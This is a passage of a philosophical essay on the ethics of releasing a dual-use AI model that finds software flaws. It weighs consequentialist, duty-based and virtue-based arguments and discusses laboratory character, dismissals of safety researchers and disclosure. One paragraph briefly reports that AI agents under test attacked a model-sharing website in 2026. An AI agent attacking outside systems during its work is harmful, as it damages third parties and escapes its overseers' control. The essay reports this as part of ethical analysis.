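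On her account, people must answer for what someone else does if they could reasonably foresee it and gave that person the means or the opportunity. Answering for it means considering it seriously beforehand and being able to justify going ahead. They also have a duty to try to prevent the harm, which is stronger than everyone's general duty to prevent wrongdoing. A laboratory that has published a flaw-finding model would therefore owe hospitals more help with their patching than a laboratory that never built one.

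Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, is more lenient about a similar case. A scientist publishes basic research on cells, including a detailed description of how it could be used to make bacteria more dangerous, and some months later somebody uses it in an attack. Ehni compares the scientist to a person who leaves a pile of stones somewhere and remarks that stones can go through windows. That may be harmless, but it is negligent if people nearby are looking for stones to throw and the person should have known it. Even then, Ehni finds only a low degree of responsibility, though he adds that this can still be the basis of strict duties when the outcome is fatal. With software flaws, people are undoubtedly looking for stones, since criminal gangs make a living from exploiting such flaws.

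Some ethicists reject the distinction between doing and allowing harm. *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, which argues for a duty to support scientific research, maintains that failing to prevent harm is as reprehensible as causing it directly. If so, a laboratory that withholds its model is as much to blame for the attacks it could have prevented as a laboratory that releases its model is for the attacks it made possible, and both must decide by comparing outcomes. Most deontologists would object that this view makes a person who ignores a famine appeal as bad as a poisoner. They can still accept the article's more modest claim that we should prevent serious harm when we reasonably can, which is enough to support the duties to warn and to share knowledge.

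### Whether the attacker's choice excuses the developer

The attacker in these cases freely chooses to do wrong, and some scientists have concluded that misuse is not their business. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin considered it a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view scientific isolationism and compares scientists with arms manufacturers. A manufacturer can also say that it does not intend anyone to misuse its weapons and is not directly responsible when they do. Douglas allows that these facts may weaken the manufacturer's obligation to consider how customers will use the weapons, but few people think they remove that obligation.

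He thinks the division of moral labour is a better argument for isolationism. A lawyer may argue for one side only, because the court is responsible for justice as a whole. Similarly, researchers could concentrate on research while regulators with security expertise judged the risk of misuse. This would avoid duplicated work and leave the judgement to the people best qualified to make it.

Douglas replies first that this arrangement excuses researchers only if regulators do their part, and in 2014 he found that most funders and ethics committees did not consider misuse at all. Governments have become more active since then, but an order issued after launch, like the one against Fable 5, does not replace a check beforehand. Second, he argues that even with good regulators, researchers should make at least a cursory assessment when there is a clear and severe risk, because it takes little effort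 and might prevent a disaster. These are the cases in which it was already hard to decide whether to publish, so the division of labour does not spare researchers that decision.

Douglas also considers the excuse that someone else would have produced the same knowledge. He answers first that restraint can work. In January 2012, the researchers who were making bird flu spread between ferrets agreed to stop for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year even though any of them could have broken the agreement. His second answer applies even if one laboratory's restraint changes nothing. Many people think they should limit their own carbon emissions, however tiny the effect, to avoid belonging to a group that together does wrong. A laboratory may have the same reason not to join developers who together arm criminals.

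A more recent argument divides responsibility by control. In dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay that describes the position as of July 2026, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal argues that several parties handle open weights and each should answer for what it controls. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. The website that hosts the files controls its security checks and what it tells people about a model's origin. A company that builds a product on the model decides which data and tools the model can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it. By the same reasoning, Drupal's programmers are not to blame when someone builds a fraudulent website with their code.

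This is convincing for honest companies that connect a model to the wrong database, but less so for attackers, who build their own tools and can leave out every safeguard. Developers cannot control downloaded copies, so linking responsibility to control also makes the decision to publish more important. The dri.es essay concedes that when a model makes catastrophe much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. The essay would let governments block a release only if the model made mass-casualty or comparably systemic harm much easier than existing tools do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Its author had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous.

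That is a test for governments, though, and a developer may have duties long before a government would be justified in stopping it. The essay's comparison with drink-driving supports this. Drivers must obey limits on blood alcohol, but in many American states a bar is also liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later injures someone, even though the driver is guilty too. Similarly, a developer can be partly responsible for an attack without the attacker being any less guilty. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) extends the point to institutions, arguing that ethical review should look beyond researchers' intentions to how research is organised, governed and rewarded.

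### Double effect

Intention matters more in the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. He thought that private individuals must never kill intentionally, but that people defending themselves may intend only to save their own lives while foreseeing that the attacker will die. As Uniacke sets out the modern doctrine, it permits an act with a foreseen bad effect under four conditions:

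1. The act is good in itself, or at least not wrong.
2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The act produces the good effect directly, and not by means of the bad effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

Her example is a driver whose brakes fail on a hill. The driver may swerve to avoid oncoming traffic and some children on a crossing, even though the car will hit a pedestrian, because swerving would work just as well if the car missed him. It would be wrong to save the children by using an innocent person as a human shield, because the harm to that person would be the means of saving them.

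Uniacke points out two important differences between dual-use decisions and the seemingly similar case of the driver. The driver is practically certain to hit the pedestrian, whereas misuse of research is only possible, and often nobody can estimate its probability. The driver also injures the pedestrian directly, whereas research does harm only if another person chooses to misuse it.

Uniacke thinks researchers have a demanding duty despite these differences, because the doctrine never implied that people have no responsibility for harm they don't intend. The driver still has to sound the horn, and anyone who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Researchers who foresee misuse and would enable it must therefore try to prevent it. Selgelid takes this to mean that researchers should minimise the risks of their work, and that their funders presumably should too.

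The conditions about intention in the doctrine of double effect do not help much with the flaw-finding model. The laboratory does not intend an attack whichever option it chooses, and maintainers benefit because the model finds flaws, not because criminals attack anyone. The doctrine would condemn a laboratory that published the weights hoping that a wave of attacks would frighten hospitals into patching their software, but few laboratories plan that. The remaining questions are whether the benefit is great enough and whether the laboratory has done what it reasonably can to reduce the risk. Uniacke herself wonders whether anyone needs the doctrine to see that these questions matter.

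### A right not to be exposed to risk

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that expected-value calculations ignore who bears a risk and who gains from it. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he does not. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

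One way to protect people like the repairman is to say that anyone with a right not to be killed also has a right that nobody increase their risk of being killed. Hansson shows that this would make society impossible. Anyone who drives through a town slightly increases the risk to everyone who lives there, so nobody could drive.

The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that a tradition that counts the theft of a penny as a violation of rights has no principled way to decide which violations are too small to matter. Hansson thinks it also has no principled way to decide which risks are improbable enough to ignore. Requiring consent instead would let everyone in a town forbid everyone else to drive or to heat their houses with coal.

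Hansson's own answer, as Selgelid reports it, is to keep the right but let other considerations override it. People may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because the people it endangers also depend on ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive.

Selgelid doubts that science as a whole would meet Hansson's condition, since some people exposed to its risks gain much less from it than others do. If the condition were absolute, even enormous benefits to nearly everyone could not justify a small unfairness. Selgelid therefore suggests that overriding the right is more acceptable the fairer the system is and the more it benefits those at risk.

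The difference between the two versions matters for the flaw-finding model. If the laboratory publishes the weights, a large hospital with its own programmers can use them to protect itself, while a village clinic with no programmers may gain nothing and face more attackers. On Hansson's version, the clinic has a complaint that the hospital's gains cannot offset. Selgelid's version would let the laboratory partly address that complaint, for instance by giving the clinic free patches and someone to install them. But his version does not specify how much fairness is required, and a laboratory could easily persuade itself that it had done enough.

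### Care, warning and freedom of research

Ehni lists four duties that scientists might have when others could misuse their work: to refrain from some research, to look systematically for possible misuses so that they can warn of them, to inform the authorities, and to keep dangerous results secret. He regards these as imperfect duties in Kant's sense, meaning that what they require depends on the circumstances and on practical judgement. He also thinks that scientific institutions should take over as much of the burden as possible from individual scientists.

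A duty of care, meaning a duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others, needs limits. Kuhlau and colleagues' *Taking due care* (2008) assesses six proposed obligations for life scientists by asking what harm they can be expected to prevent. It concludes that preventing or responding to bioterrorism is beyond their responsibility. It is more reasonable to expect them to consider the possible negative implications of their research, protect access to sensitive materials and knowledge, and report activities of concern. The duty covers harm that is foreseeable and highly probable, and even the reasonable obligations are conditional. Kuhlau's thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research*, adds that scientists should occasionally limit the spread of their findings.

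A duty that covers only "highly probable" harm can miss severe but unlikely harms from AI. It is highly probable that some criminal will try out a published flaw-finding model, but a 0.5% chance of an attack costing $30 billion falls below that threshold, so a laboratory could ignore it without breaching the duty. The Montréal Declaration's prudence clause has the same gap. A duty theorist can close it by lowering the required probability as the potential harm increases. That is sensible, but it makes the duty depend on the same estimates as an expected-value calculation.

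The duty to warn is more definite. If the laboratory finds a flaw in a hospital's software during its tests, it should tell the people who maintain the software. Telling them privately first, as security researchers usually do, also respects the duty not to help attackers. According to the dri.es essay, Drupal's security team announces a flaw only once a fix is ready. Private disclosure does not work when nobody maintains the software any more. The laboratory then has to choose between warning users, who may be able to switch the program off, and keeping quiet to avoid helping attackers.

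Rights to do research and to benefit from it weigh on the other side. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The later International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits governments to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. Neither right obviously entitles anyone to download a particular model. A hospital, for example, can benefit from the flaw-finding model by receiving patches.

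Freedom of research protects scientists mainly against interference by the state. Selgelid argues that a government needs stronger grounds to censor a study than to refuse to fund it, because censorship interferes directly with academic freedom and freedom of speech. But Douglas points out that the freedom to publish does not help scientists decide whether they should. He also rejects the idea that the value of knowledge for its own sake always outweighs the harm people might do with it. If it did, societies should fund schools and hospitals only to the extent that doing so helped science.

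The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Ehni discusses, thought scientists could claim to be free of all restrictions only while science was pure contemplation. Outside mathematics and cosmology, he thought, science had become inseparable from technology. His argument applies with some force to a laboratory whose research result is a working tool.

### The three options again

Some cases are easy to decide. The laboratory must not sell the model, at any price, to a gang it knows extorts hospitals, because it would be supplying the means for attacks it foresees. It must not publish the weights without testing the model, because it cannot minimise risks it has not looked for. It must also report the flaws it has already found. An expected-value calculation would usually support the same conclusions, but a duty theorist does not need one to reach them.

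The choice between publishing and withholding is harder, because the duty to help maintainers conflicts with the duty not to arm attackers. Both are pro tanto duties, and the philosopher W. D. Ross held that only judgement about the particular case can show which is stronger. A duty theorist can still argue that the benefits of publishing must exceed the harms by some margin, because publishing would enable harm while withholding would only fail to prevent it. The duties do not settle how large that margin must be. The laboratory can also help maintainers without giving them the model. It could run the model on the code of any volunteer who asks, after checking that the person maintains the program, and send back a list of flaws.

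A strict reading causes a different problem. If the laboratory must never give anyone the means to do foreseeable harm, it may not release the model in any form, since some attackers will get through the vetting. It could not even help issue patches, because attackers compare a repaired program with the old version to learn where the flaw was, and then target computers whose owners have not updated. If the laboratory also had an equally strict duty to prevent harm, every option would be wrong, because withholding the model would leave the flaws in place for criminals to find.

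The best reply is that neither duty is absolute. Uniacke calls the obligation not to provide the means of harm strong but explicitly not absolute, and "foreseeable" has to mean more than "conceivable". Douglas suggests looking for a clear way to turn the knowledge into a weapon and evidence that some group wants to do so. Selling kitchen knives would fail any strict test, but a shopkeeper does nothing wrong by selling one to a customer they have no reason to suspect. Publishing the flaw-finding model is different because the method of attack is obvious and the gangs already exist. Vetted access also needs justifying, but careful vetting and monitoring may be enough.

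On this reading, the duties favour giving only vetted users access to the model and providing patches to everyone else. Once maintainers have had time to repair the worst flaws, the laboratory would need a better reason to keep the model from the volunteers it turned away.

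## The character of researchers and laboratories

A laboratory that gives vetted users access to its model and gives everyone else patches must still decide for itself which volunteers to turn away, how long to keep the model back, and whether it has done enough for a clinic that cannot install its own patches. It could make each of these choices in its own interest without openly breaking any duty. Virtue ethicists start with the people who make the choices.

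A virtue is a settled disposition to notice, feel and act in certain ways for certain reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), someone who deals honestly only because it is the best policy, or for fear of getting caught, is not an honest person, because an honest person avoids lying because it would be lying. Virtues also require practical wisdom. We don't blame a kind child who does harm by not knowing how to help, but we do blame adults who do harm by being thoughtless or short-sighted. So a researcher who publishes a dangerous model out of generosity, without checking what attackers could do with it, lacks the full virtue.

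### Virtues for a release decision

Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, grouped the principles that recur in AI ethics guidelines and asked which character traits would lead people to follow them voluntarily. He identified justice, honesty, responsibility and care. He added prudence and fortitude, which help people act on the other four despite their own biases and pressure from others. The last column below applies his list to the flaw-finding model.

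| Virtue | What Hagendorff means by it | What it might involve here |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Treating people fairly, without favouritism | Considering village clinics as well as large hospitals |
| Honesty | Being open about methods, shortcomings and mistakes | Publishing test results that make the model look dangerous |
| Responsibility | Feeling accountable for a technology and its outcomes | Helping maintainers with patches after the release |
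| Care | Sensing other people's needs and wanting to address them | Finding out what an attack would do to a hospital's patients |
| Prudence | Recognising one's own biases | Asking whether a risk estimate is low because the launch would be profitable |
| Fortitude | Sticking to moral ideals under pressure, and speaking up | Insisting on a test that would delay the launch |

Malik and ul Haq (2025), in *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of Generative AI*, apply a shorter list of virtues to dangerous models and findings. They write that a virtuous researcher or laboratory would weigh the risks carefully before acting, have the courage to disclose when that is difficult or unpopular, and take responsibility for the later effects. They think these virtues favour cautious, staged disclosure when the risk is high and defences are weak.

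Courage can support either openness or restraint. It takes courage to publish a finding that embarrasses one's employer, and to delay a launch when rivals are going ahead. Malik and ul Haq use "prudence" to mean the careful weighing of risks, whereas Hagendorff uses it to mean something closer to self-knowledge. A laboratory needs both kinds of prudence, because people can weigh risks carefully and still deceive themselves.

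Neither list settles whether to publish. Hagendorff places the principle of open source under honesty, and the principles of security and precaution under care. The Montréal Declaration's conflict between openness and prudence therefore becomes a conflict between the virtues of honesty and care.

### Two laboratories with different motives

Suppose that two laboratories build the same model for finding software flaws, and both withhold it. The first is public-minded and withholds the model because it fears attacks on hospitals. The second is a commercial laboratory that gives the same reason in its press release, but it withholds the model because it sells a service that scans software for flaws, and customers with the model could do the scanning themselves.

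Both decisions keep the model from the same maintainers and the same attackers, so consequentialists would judge them alike. Virtue ethicists disagree among themselves. Michael Slote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, holds that an act is right or wrong because of the agent's actual motives. On this view, the public-minded laboratory acted rightly and the commercial one wrongly. Linda Zagzebski asks instead whether a virtuously motivated person would do that sort of thing. If such a person would withhold the model, both laboratories did the right thing, though the commercial one did it for the wrong reason.

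Zagzebski's answer seems better here. A hospital is equally safe from the model whichever laboratory withholds it. Slote's view also implies that the commercial laboratory can't act rightly unless it changes its motives, since publishing the model for attention would be wrong too.

The commercial laboratory was also wrong to mislead the public about its reasons, even if every sentence in the press release was true. Duty theorists would object to that as well. People who have seen one company use safety as a pretext will also be slower to believe the public-minded laboratory.

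The laboratories' motives matter more as time passes. Once maintainers have repaired the worst flaws, the public-minded laboratory no longer has its main reason to withhold the model, but the commercial one still does. If a rival publishes a similar model first, the commercial laboratory has no market left to protect and might release its own for the publicity, while many hospitals have yet to patch their systems. It would also be reluctant to give vetted access to a defender that competed with it. Anyone deciding whether to trust these laboratories should therefore care about their motives, even if both were right to withhold the model at first.

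Malik and ul Haq recommend that a laboratory delaying a release explain why, what would trigger a later release, and what it is doing in the meantime to reduce the risk. They think explaining the decision also signals prudence rather than a wish for control. The explanation alone signals very little, because the commercial laboratory can write one just as well. But a promise to publish once maintainers have patched the worst flaws would make a pretext harder to keep up, because the laboratory must eventually publish or visibly break its word.

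Most real laboratories probably have both motives. Virtue ethicists in Aristotle's tradition distinguish full virtue from continence, or strength of will, which means doing what one should despite wanting to do otherwise. A laboratory that badly wants the revenue but withholds the model for the hospitals' sake would be continent, and the public could hardly ask for more. Malik and ul Haq, reasoning from duty, require that disclosure decisions not favour the developer's interests, such as competitive advantage, over the public good. This requirement allows a developer to profit from a decision it would have made anyway.

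### The objection that virtue ethics gives no guidance

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argues that the words for virtues and vices supply rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable", which can guide a laboratory that doesn't know what a virtuous person would do. The vice words are especially useful because there are so many. It would be irresponsible to publish the weights without testing the model, grasping to charge a hospital for telling it about a flaw in its own software, and presumptuous to assume that no attacker could get through the vetting.

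Rules like these exclude some options, but applying them requires facts they don't contain. Publishing the model might be generous if the chance of an attack is 0.5% and reckless if it is 5%. The rules also don't help much when none of the remaining options is vicious, as when the laboratory is choosing between three months of vetted access and six.

*Normative Virtue Ethics* (Hursthouse, 1996) argues that virtue ethics can resolve the dilemmas that have a resolution, without assuming that all of them do. Hursthouse's defenders add that duty-based ethics has the same difficulty and also relies on someone wise enough to see which consideration is stronger in the particular case. Ross said much the same about pro tanto duties. This is a fair reply, but practical wisdom comes from experience, and before 2026 hardly anyone had had to decide what to do with a model like Mythos Preview. Security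 researchers probably have the closest experience, because they have handled dangerous flaws for decades.

### Whether a laboratory can have a character

Companies have no feelings, so it may seem a mistake to call one honest or brave. One answer is that a company is honest if most of its staff are. The philosopher Reza Lahroodi's counterexample is a church committee whose members are each open-minded about gay rights but become closed-minded when they meet, perhaps because they worry about how powerful outsiders will react. A laboratory of careful researchers could release models recklessly for similar reasons.

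In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker (2009) argues that a group has a virtue when its members jointly commit to a good end and reliably achieve it, even if they don't privately care about that end. Four soldiers on night watch are vigilant if each faces a different direction and together they reliably spot the enemy, whatever their motives. A team that tests models for dangerous abilities could be vigilant in the same way. But a group does not have a virtue if its good results come from luck. A debating society is not fair-minded if its members' prejudices just happen to cancel out. Similarly, a laboratory is not prudent if its releases are safe only because a reckless sales team and an obstructive legal department happen to balance each other.

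*A Theory of Collective Virtue* (Baddorf and McKay, 2024) argues that an organisation can have virtues without having a mind. It needs fairly broad and stable dispositions that resemble a person's virtue in what they do and what they concern, as courage concerns danger. The philosopher Cordell would call such dispositions desirable structural features rather than virtues. Baddorf and McKay reply that people can reasonably admire or disdain an organisation for its character, and that staff care more about belonging to a vicious organisation than to one with a harmful feature.

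This dispute matters little for release decisions, because both sides would examine the same things: what the laboratory pays and promotes people for, whether researchers can object to a launch without risking their jobs, and whether the laboratory publishes results that count against it. Incentives, channels for dissent and candour play roughly the same roles in an organisation as motives, conscience and honesty do in a person.

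The character of researchers and laboratories may matter more than written principles. Hagendorff cites research in which a code of ethics had no significant effect on software developers' decisions, and other research linking a caring climate at work to more ethical behaviour. He recommends managers who set a good example, less time pressure, and openness to outside criticism. Other researchers have struggled to reproduce some of the psychology he relies on, such as experiments in which reminders of money made people less helpful, but it is plausible even without those experiments that revenue influences companies.

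*The moral status of institutional negligence* (Mukherji, 2025) argues that institutions are to blame for negligent harm they never intended, because they could have shaped their character to avoid much of it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack that November, he similarly blamed an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, The Vanguard USA, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem, and that it had published a technical report and commissioned an independent one. If the other laboratories have the same problem, the attack is weaker evidence about OpenAI's character in particular,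 though the whole industry could share the fault.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for violating clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that all three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled.

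As with the two laboratories that withhold a model, outsiders can see the decision but not the motive. A company that wants to protect its trade secrets and one that wants to silence its critics could issue the same statement. Secrecy about how a model works is not in itself a bad sign. Anthropic had just agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, much the same access as its own employees, but it too kept model designs off limits. In a note that appears in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders also said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. They gave no details, so outsiders can't weigh the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring a character trait from a single act, especially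 when the reasons for it are unknown, and this warning applies to both the company and the researchers.

Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or to raise safety concerns. If so, OpenAI is less likely to learn that a model is dangerous before releasing it, even if all three dismissals were justified. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the company to protect whistleblowers. Malik and ul Haq likewise want organisations to reward responsible disclosure rather than punish whistleblowers, but the two sides disagree about whether the researchers acted responsibly.

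Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would protect employees who follow them and make a justified dismissal easier to defend. OpenAI's candour will be easier to judge from what it lets outside assessors see and publish than from either side's account of the dismissals. The company says it is finalising contracts with assessors. It has also run a pilot in which researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems. However, METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share.

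### What character adds to calculation and duty

People who reject virtue ethics as an account of right action still have a reason to care about character, because applying the other theories requires information that comes largely from the laboratory. In the earlier numerical example, vetted access has a higher expected value than open weights if the probability of an attack is 2%. At 1%, open weights have the higher value, by 600 to 470. A laboratory eager to publish could therefore reverse the result by halving its estimate, and outsiders could hardly prove the new figure wrong. A laboratory could also abuse the duty to take reasonable precautions, since it knows best which precautions it considered and rejected.

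Penalties can only partly replace good character. Hagendorff warns that an organisation's staff are likely to behave well only in the areas its ethics programme covers, and that individuals who gain from misconduct may weigh the gain against the fine. An outside review board can check the figures a laboratory reports, but may never see those the laboratory discarded.

The researchers who made the original estimate would know that somebody had halved it. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff objections have been surprisingly effective, partly because many people in these companies want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing them. That gives honest researchers some influence even in a badly run laboratory, if they are willing to risk their jobs.

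## Whether one ethical theory is enough

Consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics each leave the laboratory with hard choices. Malik and ul Haq conclude that no single theory is sufficient and that developers should combine all three. They don't spell out the argument, but it presumably runs like this:

1. Each of the three theories either leaves out something that matters to release decisions or gives no verdict in some important cases.
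2. A theory with such a gap cannot settle release decisions alone.
3. So none of the three can settle release decisions alone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are open to challenge.

### What the theories leave out

An omission counts against a theory only if the omitted thing matters. Consequentialists know that expected value ignores whether a laboratory caused an attack or only enabled it, but many reply that the distinction doesn't matter to the hospital's patients, so the theory is right to ignore it. Their critics need an independent reason to think such distinctions matter.

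In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagined a case where keeping a promise to one person would do 1,000 units of good, breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for somebody else, and nothing else differs between the two acts. Ross thought that people, on reflection, would consider it a duty to break the promise only if the gain were much larger. If he is right, promises matter apart from the good that comes of keeping them.

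Monists, who believe in a single fundamental principle or value, can reply in several ways. A consequentialist can treat promises and honesty as rules of thumb. Expected value still determines what is right, but the laboratory keeps its word because it would be bad at calculating when to break it. This accounts for most of a laboratory's day-to-day decisions. But people should drop a rule of thumb when they know that breaking it would do more good, and in Ross's example they do know. A consequentialist has to say that the promise should be broken if breaking it produces 1,001 units of good and keeping it produces 1,000, and some are happy to say so.

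Another reply is to count duties as values within outcomes. If a broken promise is bad in itself, worth minus 50 units, then keeping it is better, by 1,000 units to 951. This approach runs into difficulty when violating a duty once would stop someone else from violating it twice. Suppose a rival is about to sell flaw-finding models to two criminal gangs, and our laboratory can prevent this only by selling one to a third gang. If arming a gang is simply a bad outcome, the laboratory should make the sale, because one armed gang is better than two. A duty theorist would refuse, because the duty is to avoid arming gangs oneself, not to minimize how many are armed.

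The consequentialist could add that the laboratory should count its own sale as especially bad. The two theories would then agree, but only because the consequentialist had copied the other theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Value Pluralism* mention an argument that every moral theory can be described in consequentialist terms, which would make consequentialism trivial.

### Missing facts and missing verdicts

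Monists have a better reply to the charge that consequentialism gives no verdict when the probability of an attack is unknown. The theory still implies a right answer, but the laboratory doesn't know enough to work it out. Duty theorists and virtue ethicists need the same probability, so adding their theories would not supply it.

Selgelid points out that even if analysts had measured every risk and benefit with confidence, somebody would still have to decide how to weigh them. People can reasonably disagree, for example, about whether scientific knowledge is valuable for its own sake or only for what it makes possible. In the earlier numerical example, with a 2% chance of an attack, publishing the weights was worth $300 million and vetted access $440 million. Publishing would be the better option, at $500 million, if what outside researchers would learn from the weights is worth another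 $200 million for its own sake, and no study of attackers could show whether it is.

A consequentialist who thinks that only well-being matters can close the gap by saying that knowledge has no value for its own sake, but many people would dispute that. The gap may also reopen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that "well-being" may be a name for several things, such as pleasure, health and a sense of achievement. If it is, somebody would have to weigh those against each other.

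The other two theories sometimes give no verdict even when all the facts are known, for example when two absolute duties conflict or when none of the remaining options is vicious.

So the first premise is roughly true of the three theories as people usually state them. Whether the second is true depends on what "settle" means. A theory could determine which option is right without anyone being able to work it out. If settling a decision means that a laboratory can use the theory to work out what to do, a theory with gaps fails wherever it has them. Even then, combining the three theories might not help, since they can all have the same gap, and some other single theory might be enough.

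### DALL-E and Stable Diffusion

Brusseau, in *Acceleration AI Ethics*, argues that the future of AI depends less on ethical conclusions than on which ethics people use to reach them. He compares two text-to-image generators from 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. OpenAI at first admitted only 400 users so that its staff could review the pictures they made. Stability let anyone use its model without giving a name or an email address. US congresswoman Anna Eshoo wrote a letter urging officials to control the release of unsafe models, using Stability's as her example. Brusseau pasted the letter's text into both generators. DALL-E rejected it as a possible breach of the content policy, and Stable Diffusion produced a ghostly, meaningless image.

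On Brusseau's account, the two companies could have agreed about every fact and still acted differently. In what he calls conventional AI ethics, uncertainty about a model's effects is a reason to wait, and developers have to justify each release. He contrasts this with an "acceleration" ethics, in which uncertainty is a reason to go ahead. On this view, innovation is valuable in itself, so anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it, and the remedy for problems caused by technology is more technology. Stability, for instance, offered $200,000 for the best open-source detector of fake images.

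Neither outlook is one of the three standard theories. A consequentialist could accept or reject the idea that innovation is good in itself, so two consequentialists with identical forecasts could make opposite decisions. This supports the first premise in a way Brusseau doesn't discuss, because consequentialism doesn't determine a release decision unless one also specifies what is valuable and how to act when the effects are unknown.

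The comparison is weaker as an explanation of what the companies did, because Stability had planned a more gradual release than the one that happened. Some of the dispute was also about facts. Brusseau sets aside whether prizes lead to working safeguards, because he considers that an empirical question rather than an ethical one. Kapoor and colleagues later judged that open image models had added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. Anyone who puts the burden of proof on critics should accept that evidence like this partly meets it.

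### Four claims that people call pluralism

Writers who reject reliance on one theory may have any of four claims in mind:

| Claim | Could a single theory still be true? | What the laboratory would need |
|---|---|---|
| There are several basic values | Yes, if it includes all of them | A way to compare, say, patients' safety with the growth of knowledge |
| Several theories each hold part of the truth | Yes, but it would be a new one, made from the parts | A reason for keeping some parts and dropping others |
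| We are unsure which theory is true | Yes | A rule for acting under moral uncertainty |
| Citizens reasonably disagree | Yes | A decision that people with different values can accept |

The main evidence for several basic values is the regret people can feel even after choosing rightly. A laboratory that rightly decides on vetted access may still regret that a volunteer in a village went without the model. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams, whose arguments the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, thought that monists cannot explain such regret, because nobody has reason to regret getting more rather than less of the same thing. Thomas Hurka replies that someone who gives ten units of pleasure to one person instead of five to another can sensibly regret that the other got none. Monists also say that their view is simpler, and that a bare list of values doesn't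 explain why those things are on it. Regret alone probably doesn't settle the matter. We should choose monism for its simplicity only if monists can explain our other judgements equally well, and they struggle to explain the case of the promise worth 1,000 units.

The claim that several ethical theories are each partly true is harder to state than it looks. Consequentialists believe that only consequences make an act right, so someone who thinks duties also matter has kept the most plausible part of consequentialism, that consequences matter, but rejected the theory itself.

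A monist can accept the last two claims in the table. Even someone certain that consequentialism is true might think a company should not impose it on everyone else. Selgelid wants policy on dangerous research to reflect citizens' values and attitudes to risk as far as possible, and he could want that even if philosophers had proved one theory correct.

*Moral pluralism* (Weinstock, 1998) distinguishes pluralists from relativists because pluralists accept rational limits on what can count as a moral value. Pluralism therefore does not imply that any set of values is as good as any other, and a laboratory cannot make its share price a basic value by declaring it one.

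People often treat a reason for one of the four claims as a reason for another. Harris and Dubljević (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, trace a shift in AI ethics from monism to pluralism and find pluralism compelling. One reason they give is that pluralism matches the many dimensions of the problems AI raises, which is relevant to how many values there are. Another is that pluralism supports legitimacy in different social settings, which is relevant to what people will accept.

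### Ross's duties

A single ethical theory can contain several basic principles, as Ross's does. His list, which he did not claim was complete, has seven kinds of duty: keeping promises and telling the truth, making amends for wrongs, returning favours, seeing that people get the happiness they deserve, doing good, improving oneself, and not injuring others. A laboratory could have several of these duties at once. It may have promised early customers access to the next model. It may also owe something to the volunteers whose public code it used for training, and amends to a clinic harmed by an earlier release.

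These duties are all pro tanto. (Ross's own term was "prima facie", and he apologised for it because it suggests that the duty may be an illusion.) He compared the duties to forces. Gravity pulls a body one way, but how the body moves depends on all the forces acting on it. A duty still matters when a stronger one outweighs it, so someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel some compunction and try to make it up to the other person. On this view, a laboratory that rightly turns volunteers away owes them something, such as patches, even if the same effort would do slightly more good elsewhere.

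Ross thought the general duties were as evident as the axioms of mathematics, but that a verdict about a particular act was only a considered opinion. His critics object that this opinion is arbitrary without a ranking of the duties. Ross replied that a consequentialist who values both knowledge and pleasure must also judge which matters more, with no formula for doing so. He was right about that, but his reply doesn't apply to a consequentialist who values only pleasure, and it doesn't show that his own verdicts aren't arbitrary.

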